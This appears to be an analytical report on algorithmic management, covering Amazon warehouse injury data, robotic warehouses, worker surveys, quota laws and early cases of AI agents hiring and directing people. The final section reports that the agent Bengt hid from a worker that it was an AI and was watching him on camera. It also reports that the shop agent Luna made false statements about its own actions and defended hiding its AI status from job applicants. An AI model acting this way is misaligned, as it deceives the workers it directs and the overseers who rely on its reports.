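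Amazon's recordable injury rate can fall by 28% and still be well above its competitors'. Faster delivery doesn't show how fast pickers move, so the figures don't settle whether pace causes injuries. The rate of injuries with lost time also fell by much more than the overall rate. If these injuries made up more than about 37% of the total in 2019, the rate of all other recordable injuries must have risen. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have given more injured people light duties instead of sending them home.

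The committee also accused Amazon's first-aid centres of delaying outside treatment, which would keep some injuries out of the records. Amazon denied this and said an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping had found only small clerical errors.

Warehouse work in general remains more dangerous than most jobs. *Robotic Solutions for the Three D's* (2026), a trade press article in Occupational Health & Safety, gives Labor Department rates of 5.5 injuries per 100 workers in warehousing and 2.7 in private industry as a whole.

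### What Amazon's own teams found about pace

Early in the pandemic, injuries in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why, and the team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees.

They found more injuries where workers processed more items per hour and lifted more total weight. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. Amazon paused these warnings in March 2020 and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. The team credited both policies with reducing injuries, and estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a reported injury 15% less likely.

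Other explanations are possible. The pandemic also changed what customers ordered, who came to work and perhaps how willing people were to visit a first-aid room. An injury can also lead to a warning, since somebody with a sore shoulder picks slowly and slow workers get warnings.

Amazon's leaders decided not to keep either policy. According to the internal documents, they worried about productivity and late deliveries. They asked the team to look for ways to reduce injuries without slowing the work. The team calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour, 21% more, without more injuries. But Amazon would have had to raise unpaid time off by more than 600% and staff its warehouses 26% above its usual level. The plan also included many more written warnings, even though the team had found that injuries rise after them.

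In 2022 Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check this work, and the team reached the opposite conclusion. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people are both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". It acknowledged that it had no data on workers' targets and couldn't follow individuals over time, so some workers may have been slow because they were already hurt. One man told the Senate staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour but, months after injuring his shoulder, could manage only 55.

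Both teams could be right, because faster workers may be injured less often than slower ones even if speeding up raises each worker's own risk. Suppose a strong picker has a 4% chance of injury in a year at 200 items an hour and a 6% chance at 250, while a weaker picker has an 8% chance at 100 and a 12% chance at 150. If the strong picker works at 250 and the weaker one at 100, the faster worker has the lower risk, 6% against 8%.

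Amazon also points to a judge in Washington state who cancelled the state regulator's citations after six weeks of testimony. The judge ruled that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. The ruling does not establish that the pace is safe.

### A limit on picks per shift

In about 2021 another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, tried to work out how many items a picker in a robotic warehouse could handle without excessive risk to the lower back. It set the limit at 1,940 per ten-hour shift, or about 216 per hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 per shift. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons) by 19.1%.

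The 19.1% estimate looks doubtful because it matches the percentage reduction in picks (458/2,398). The team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. It also estimated that every additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would mean the limit reduces that risk by only about 3% or 4%.

If injury risk is proportional to the number of items picked, slowing the pace and hiring more people to pick the remaining items makes each worker safer but leaves the total number of injuries the same. A slower pace reduces the total only if risk rises faster than the number of picks, as it might once muscles are too tired to recover. Neither of the team's figures establishes that risk rises this way.

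Amazon's pilot of forced breaks provides little evidence on whether slower picking protects workers' backs, although Amazon says it showed the breaks were ineffective. The team had planned the pilot to measure disruption to operations, with too few workers to detect a change in injuries, and an Amazon witness testified that the software had failed to enforce the limit. Amazon kept an existing program that suggests a 30-second break every hour, although according to an internal document the program had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal injuries.

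Changing what people do during a shift seemed to work better. In a trial at a Washington warehouse from April to June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in another job, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%. Their average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than at the start. A three-month trial at one warehouse is weak evidence, and the fall in injuries could partly be chance. Still, assignment software can easily arrange rotation. The Senate staff saw no evidence that Amazon made this program permanent, though the company has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

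### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

In many newer warehouses, robots bring the shelves to a picker, who stays at a workstation and takes the items the system specifies. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) uses yearly records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020 to study how this affects injuries.

Burtch and colleagues distinguished severe injuries, which made people miss work, from non-severe ones, which did not. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries. The robots take over much of the lifting and walking, leaving people with repetitive reaching at a higher speed. The researchers attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the faster pace.

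George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that minor injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting than at older sites, but some reported pick rates two to three times as high, and the repetition burned out some workers.

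With these percentages, robots raise the total number of injuries unless severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of the total beforehand (0.77/1.17 ≈ 0.66). If output per worker doubled along with the pick rate, a 77% rise in minor injuries per worker would be a fall of about 11% per item (1.77/2 ≈ 0.89). The firm could then fill the same number of orders with fewer workers and fewer injuries, though each remaining worker would have more minor injuries on average.

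Other comparisons disagree even about serious injuries. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported by Engadget, found that serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries. Different definitions may explain part of the conflict. Burtch and colleagues classify a strained wrist as non-severe if the picker moves to light duties, but another analyst could reasonably call it serious. Amazon's figures are also more recent, and the company may have improved its robotic sites in the meantime.

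None of these comparisons isolates the effect of instructions, because a robotic warehouse also has different equipment, a different layout and usually a faster pace.

### Less discretion at the same pace

A survey at another company comes closer to separating them. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, analysed answers from 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses of one American online retailer. Some warehouses used robots, some used conveyor belts, and in the rest people pulled carts by hand. All the warehouses had the same roles and products, and neither productivity standards nor actual productivity differed significantly between the three kinds.

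Workers in robotic warehouses nevertheless reported less control over their tasks, less variety and less support from supervisors and colleagues than workers in cart warehouses. They were less satisfied with their jobs, felt more alienated (cut off from their work and from other people) and were more inclined to quit. Physical demands were about the same. Kowalski attributes these differences mainly to how the robots guide the work. The robots choose the route, and workers have to wait for them before starting the next task and don't need to know where items are stored.

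Monitoring could be another explanation, since only workers with robots could see their productivity in real time. But workers in conveyor warehouses, who had no such display, were about as dissatisfied and alienated, so loss of discretion probably matters separately. Confinement seems to matter too, since workers whose robots kept them at a station were worse off on most measures than those who walked around with a robot, and reported higher physical demands.

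Kowalski found little sign that the retailer had put robots in warehouses where jobs were already worse. But the study covered only 16 warehouses and had no random assignment, so differences between local managers could account for some of the results.

### When quitting reduces the gain

Workers who are inclined to quit do not always leave, but those who do could reduce a firm's gain from machine direction. The firm has to spend time finding a replacement for each one, and it loses output while the newcomer learns.

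Suppose software raises output by 22%, as in the earlier example, but workers dislike it so much that they stay for three months instead of a year. Each new worker produces half the normal amount for four weeks, and hiring one costs the equivalent of one week's output, so the firm loses three weeks' output per hire. That is about 6% of a year's output but 23% of three months', so the higher turnover cancels the gain (1.22 × 0.77/0.94 ≈ 1.00).

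But machine direction also shortens training. An employee who developed training materials for the retailer in Kowalski's study said that pickers could start working with the robots after an hour of instruction, while the older methods took several weeks to learn. If learning takes no time in the example, the firm loses only one week's output with each hire and keeps a gain of almost 20%, even though people leave after three months.

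Turnover hurts output most where workers still need skills that take time to learn, such as welding or repair. Employers have less reason to care whether workers stay when software has made them easy to replace.

### Surveys in Sweden and India

Swedish research covers a wider range of health problems. In Arbetet's *Stora risker när AI styr på lagret*, Ruben Lind, a doctoral researcher at the Karolinska Institute, says his group found more stress, headaches and bodily pain, and a higher risk of accidents, in warehouses with more algorithmic control. The article does not give the size of these differences. It also cites an EU-funded study from 2024 in which nine in ten warehouse workers reported some form of algorithmic control, so the variation is mostly in the degree of control.

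Lind gives an example that fits the multitask prediction about measured and unmeasured work. A worker who picks packaging off the floor may prevent somebody from tripping, but she earns no points for it in the system. Talking to a colleague who needs help counts as inactivity. He also says the harm seems smaller where unions are strong and took part in planning before the firm bought the software.

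In *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 gig workers who delivered food or parcels or drove passengers in Indian cities. Workers rated how much the platform constrained and monitored them, how well it supported them, for example with training and fair pay, and their own performance and wellbeing.

The study found a U-shaped pattern, but not between control and performance directly. The U describes how strongly supportive practices were linked to performance by making workers feel that they and the platform had lasting obligations to each other:

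| Workers' rating of algorithmic control | Strength of the link from support to performance |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.088 |
| Middle half | 0.041 |
| Highest quarter | 0.092 |

Support seemed to help performance about half as much at moderate levels of control as at either extreme. Its link to wellbeing was about the same at every level. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that strict control works when its rules are clear, while moderate control often leaves people confused about what the platform requires. But their survey can't test this explanation, because its questions mainly measured how strict the control was, not how clear. The U-shaped pattern in performance also disappeared when they used a simpler linear method to adjust for differences between workers.

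A cross-sectional survey, which asks each person once, cannot establish what causes what. In the Swedish survey, workers in pain may fall behind, receive more reminders from the system and so report more control. Busy warehouses may also both buy more software and demand faster work. In the Indian survey, workers in a good mood may have rated both the platform's support and their own performance more highly. Both surveys also miss anyone who had already quit, which would make the effects of control look milder than they are.

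Following the same people before and after a firm introduces the software would help with the first and last of these problems. If a firm introduced it at randomly chosen sites first, researchers could also rule out most other differences between workplaces as explanations.

### Laws on quotas

By December 2024, four American states had passed laws that require warehouse employers to tell workers what quotas they face and what happens if they miss them. The Senate staff recommended a federal version, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which would also ban quotas that prevent workers from following safety rules or from walking to and using the bathroom. Senator Markey's office (2024) says that senators reintroduced the bill in September 2024 with support from both parties.

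Such a ban could matter even in warehouses that have good safety rules. Workers told the Senate staff that they skipped steps such as using a ladder properly or asking for help with a heavy item because they would otherwise miss their rate. If a safe lift takes 20 seconds and the quota allows 12, a worker cannot both lift safely and keep up with the quota.

Relative targets are harder to regulate than fixed quotas. Amazon denies having fixed quotas and says it bases its expectations on what people at a site achieve. For jobs such as picking and packing, its system flags the slowest 5% for automatic written warnings. Somebody is always in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works. A worker can't plan her shift around a pace that will avoid a warning, as she could with a published quota, because her rank depends on how fast her colleagues work that week. In 2020 Amazon softened the rule by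 warning only people who were also below half their expected rate.

Researchers could test whether the laws reduce injuries by comparing warehouses in those states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. They would have to allow for changes in reporting, because workers who know their rights may report more injuries even as the work becomes safer.

### What an advisor planning for long-run output would avoid

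In fast-paced work, the output lost to injuries seems to give even an advisor that planned years ahead only a weak motive to protect workers' health. Suppose that slowing pickers to Project Elderwand's limit prevented every injury. It would also reduce output per picker by 19%. If 6 workers in 100 have a recordable injury each year and each loses four weeks of work, injuries take up only about 0.5% of working time. Even if each lost half a year, the share would be 3%.

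Lasting injuries can make a slower pace worthwhile when the workforce can't be replaced. As an extreme case, suppose every injured worker slowed as much as the man whose rate fell from 212 to 55, and that none recovered. The workforce would lose about 4.4% of its capacity each year and a fifth within five years, roughly as much as the slower pace would have reduced output from the start. An advisor that depended on the same people for a decade would then have good reason to slow the pace. An advisor to a firm that could easily hire replacements might not, unless someone also told it to treat workers' health as a goal in itself.

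A good planner could avoid some strain without slowing anyone down. Amazon says its software now directs people to pick and store items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. An advisor could combine this with job rotation and with breaks when a worker's movements show she is tiring.

An advisor would probably need to monitor workers closely, but it would not need to threaten them. Much of the fear workers described to the Senate staff came from warnings and possible dismissal. An advisor could use the same data to give a tired worker lighter tasks instead of a warning, provided her employer didn't also use the data to rank her.

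Loss of discretion would be the hardest harm to avoid, because an advisor that decides what people do next takes that decision away from them. It could still let them choose between tasks when the choice made little difference to the plan, and avoid confining them to one spot. In Kowalski's study, both kinds of robot directed the work, but the people who could walk around with their robots felt less alienated and were less inclined to quit.

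## Early cases of AI agents directing people

A warehouse scanner or dispatch app directs one kind of work, and workers can't discuss an instruction with it if they disagree. An AI agent is more flexible. It uses a language model to plan a task and carries out the plan with tools such as email, a phone line and a bank card. In 2026 a few companies let agents hire people and tell them what to do. These agents were closer to a superhuman advisor than warehouse software is, although they made mistakes that few shift supervisors would make.

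### A gym on a roof

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, asked its office agent Bengt, which had full internet access, to get a small gym assembled on the roof. According to Progkids, people had already bought the equipment and mounted an extra camera there for the agent.

The AI agent Bengt searched online for a worker, and one arrived by the end of the week. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him and left a good review. Andon Labs says the pay was ten times the minimum wage.

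Bengt did not tell the worker, Vadim, that it was an AI or that it was watching him on camera. Andon Labs counted both omissions as mistakes and said it would make sure the agent disclosed these facts next time. When the company phoned Vadim afterwards, he said he knew about the AI because the caller had sounded like a bot. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. He said that booking was easy and payment fast, and that he already considered gig work pretty autonomous. However, he was one well-paid worker talking to the company that hired him, and guessing that the caller was an AI wouldn't have told him about the camera.

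People chose the goal, bought the equipment and gave Bengt a view of the roof, while Bengt handled the hiring, briefing and checking. Nobody measured how long Vadim would have taken with a printed manual, so the effect of Bengt's instructions is unknown.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs began by putting AI agents in charge of vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven machines in offices, and the agents could ask Andon Labs staff to restock them for a fee, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by an agent named Luna that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock,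 set the prices, interviewed applicants and hired the staff. It has access to the security cameras, and it messages employees on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Andon Labs legally employs the two or three workers and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company, whose staff can step in.

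Luna, an AI bot, directs employees in ordinary shop work. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, gives the example of Kaia Rivera, who unlocks the shop, stocks the shelves and watches for shoplifters. Rivera called Luna the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgets things. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

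Luna also failed to apply its own rules. Its staff handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. One worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna found the handbook, which showed that it had kept the text but stopped consulting it. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

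The company later replayed the situation with other AI models. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company concluded that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. If the replay included the question about whether the worker was the right fit, it is weak evidence that any of the models would have acted unprompted. In July, Luna recorded "no issue" when another late arrival delayed opening by 91 minutes.

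The shop has not made a profit. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, citing Time, reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, a drop of about $39,000. Entrepreneur gives the loss as $62,000, perhaps because someone mistook the remaining balance for the loss. Rent alone, at $7,500 a month, would total $37,500 over that period. A human manager with the same lease might have lost money too, so the loss doesn't show how well Luna directs people.

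In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't complete the sale because nobody had authorised them to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A firm that leaves every decision to an advisor risks the same problem whenever the connection fails.

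In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026), Barmann sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. The founders told Observer that it is a stress test of what AI can handle (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026), though the shop can serve both purposes. Most of the figures come from Andon Labs, but Rivera and the two customers independently support the claim that Luna is unreliable.

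### A café that ordered 120 eggs

The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas make the coffee, while Mona handles hiring and supplies. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported more than $5,700 in sales in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Many customers came out of curiosity, so the sales are a poor measure of how well Mona manages the café.

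Some of Mona's orders did not suit the café's kitchen or menu. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". Sprudge, a coffee website, reports that Mona sometimes missed the bakery's deadline, so staff had to drop sandwiches from the menu for the day.

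In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista said the salary was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself.

### Hiring through a marketplace

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman in early 2026. The website lets AI agents search for people by location, skill and price, send them a task and pay them, typically in cryptocurrency. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that, around its launch, the site claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent. RentAHuman has since claimed over 787,000 profiles, but this figure measures how many people offer to work, not how many jobs they complete. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel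 collection that drew 30 applicants but remained undone.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI agents. Anyone can post a task, and Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reported that people still seemed to be setting up or testing many of the tasks. A common job is to hold up a sign in public. When the sign says that an AI hired the person holding it, the work is real but mainly produces publicity.

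In one of the better-documented jobs, an agent hired a content creator in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian report based on Futurism's coverage, says human operators supervised throughout. They claimed the agent made most of the decisions, including choosing the creator from dozens of applicants, but they had to pass on information from images and videos that it couldn't perceive directly. The creator released the lobster and documented each step. The system listed him as paid, but he said he had received nothing for two days' work.

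According to Futurism, a reporter who tried the site got ten follow-up messages from one agent, some only half an hour apart, asking whether he had delivered some flowers. The agent presumably had no other way to check. Bengt could look through a camera, and Amazon's system has the scans, but an agent that relies on the worker's word has to keep interrupting the worker to ask.

### A voice in the headset

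Burger King's assistant, Patty, reaches far more workplaces. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reported a trial in 500 American restaurants, and The Jerusalem Post reported plans to expand to 7,000 North American locations by the end of 2026.

Employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item or tell it to take a sold-out item off the digital menu. The Republic reports that Patty alerts the manager if the drinks machine runs low. It also checks conversations with drive-through customers for phrases such as "please" and "thank you". The company says this is a coaching aid that measures patterns across a restaurant and does not score individual workers.

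Shulman's imagined headset would talk an untrained worker through each movement. Patty mostly answers questions, so in this respect it is closer to an oracle, and the manager still decides who refills the drinks machine. The number of restaurants with Patty shows how widely the company has installed it, but not whether staff work faster or make fewer mistakes.

| Case | People directed | Who could overrule the AI | Reported result | Main source |
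|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a gym | 1 | Andon Labs | Worker hired, instructed and paid | Andon Labs |
| Running a shop | 2 or 3 | Andon Labs | No profit after five months | Andon Labs, staff and customers |
| Running a café | A few baristas | Andon Labs | Over $5,700 in sales in the first weeks | Andon Labs and staff |
| Releasing a lobster | 1 | Human operators | Lobster released, payment disputed | Operators and worker |
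| Headsets in restaurants | Staff at 500 sites | Managers | No measure of output | Burger King |

### How agents differ from scanners and apps

The agents can handle a much wider variety of tasks than a warehouse scanner, which can direct only the work its designers planned for. Luna, for example, moved from choosing candles to interviewing applicants. But Luna and Mona mostly hired, ordered and scheduled, and Rivera doesn't need an AI's instructions to stock a shelf. Bengt's job is the only case here in which an agent watched and instructed someone doing physical work, so these cases provide less evidence about machines directing labour than the phrase "AI boss" suggests.

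Conversation gives workers a way to correct a bad plan. A picker can't tell her scanner that a route makes no sense, but the baristas could tell Mona that the café had no stove. The Peruvian case-assignment program lacked this kind of soft information. The benefit lasts only if the agent remembers what people tell it, and Mona forgot even holiday requests.

Workers can also take advantage of an agent that agrees to everything. Luna's employees could get a day off just by asking, while Uber drivers who wanted higher fares had to log off together. In an earlier Andon Labs project at Anthropic's office, staff talked an agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A conversational advisor would have to distinguish useful information from claims that are merely persuasive.

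An AI agent can explain its instructions, which a scanner can't, but the explanation may be wrong. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists false statements that Luna, an AI running a shop, made about its own actions, though an AI wrote the entry's summary. Even a truthful explanation may not satisfy the person affected. When asked why its job advertisements didn't mention that an AI ran the shop, Luna replied that saying so would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. A candidate might consider that a reason to disclose it.

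### What a single job can establish

Bengt's job shows that an AI can find a stranger, brief him, watch him work and pay him, but a single case can't establish how often this would succeed. An agent that completes only one such job in 20 could still succeed on its first attempt, and companies are more likely to publicise a success or an amusing failure than a dull failure. The mistakes at the shop and the café likewise show how such systems fail, but not how common those failures would be elsewhere.

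To measure the gain, Andon Labs could hire 40 people to assemble the same equipment, give a random half guidance from Bengt by phone and the other half only a manual, and time them. If assembly times vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, this would probably detect a difference of about 18% (2.8 × 0.2 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.18). The experiment would not show how well an agent could coordinate thousands of people. A shop with three employees offers few of the opportunities for matching that software has in a city full of drivers.

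Ordinary software could already prevent some of the failures, since a time clock records every late arrival and a calendar keeps holiday requests. An agent connected to both would still need to check them without a reminder, which Luna failed to do with its handbook. More capable models may do this better, but they may also enforce the rules more strictly. In an Inc. article that The Star republished, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, warned that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless and to follow goals. Luna's employees could arrive late without losing pay or worrying about it, but an agent that pursued profit more consistently might be less lenient.
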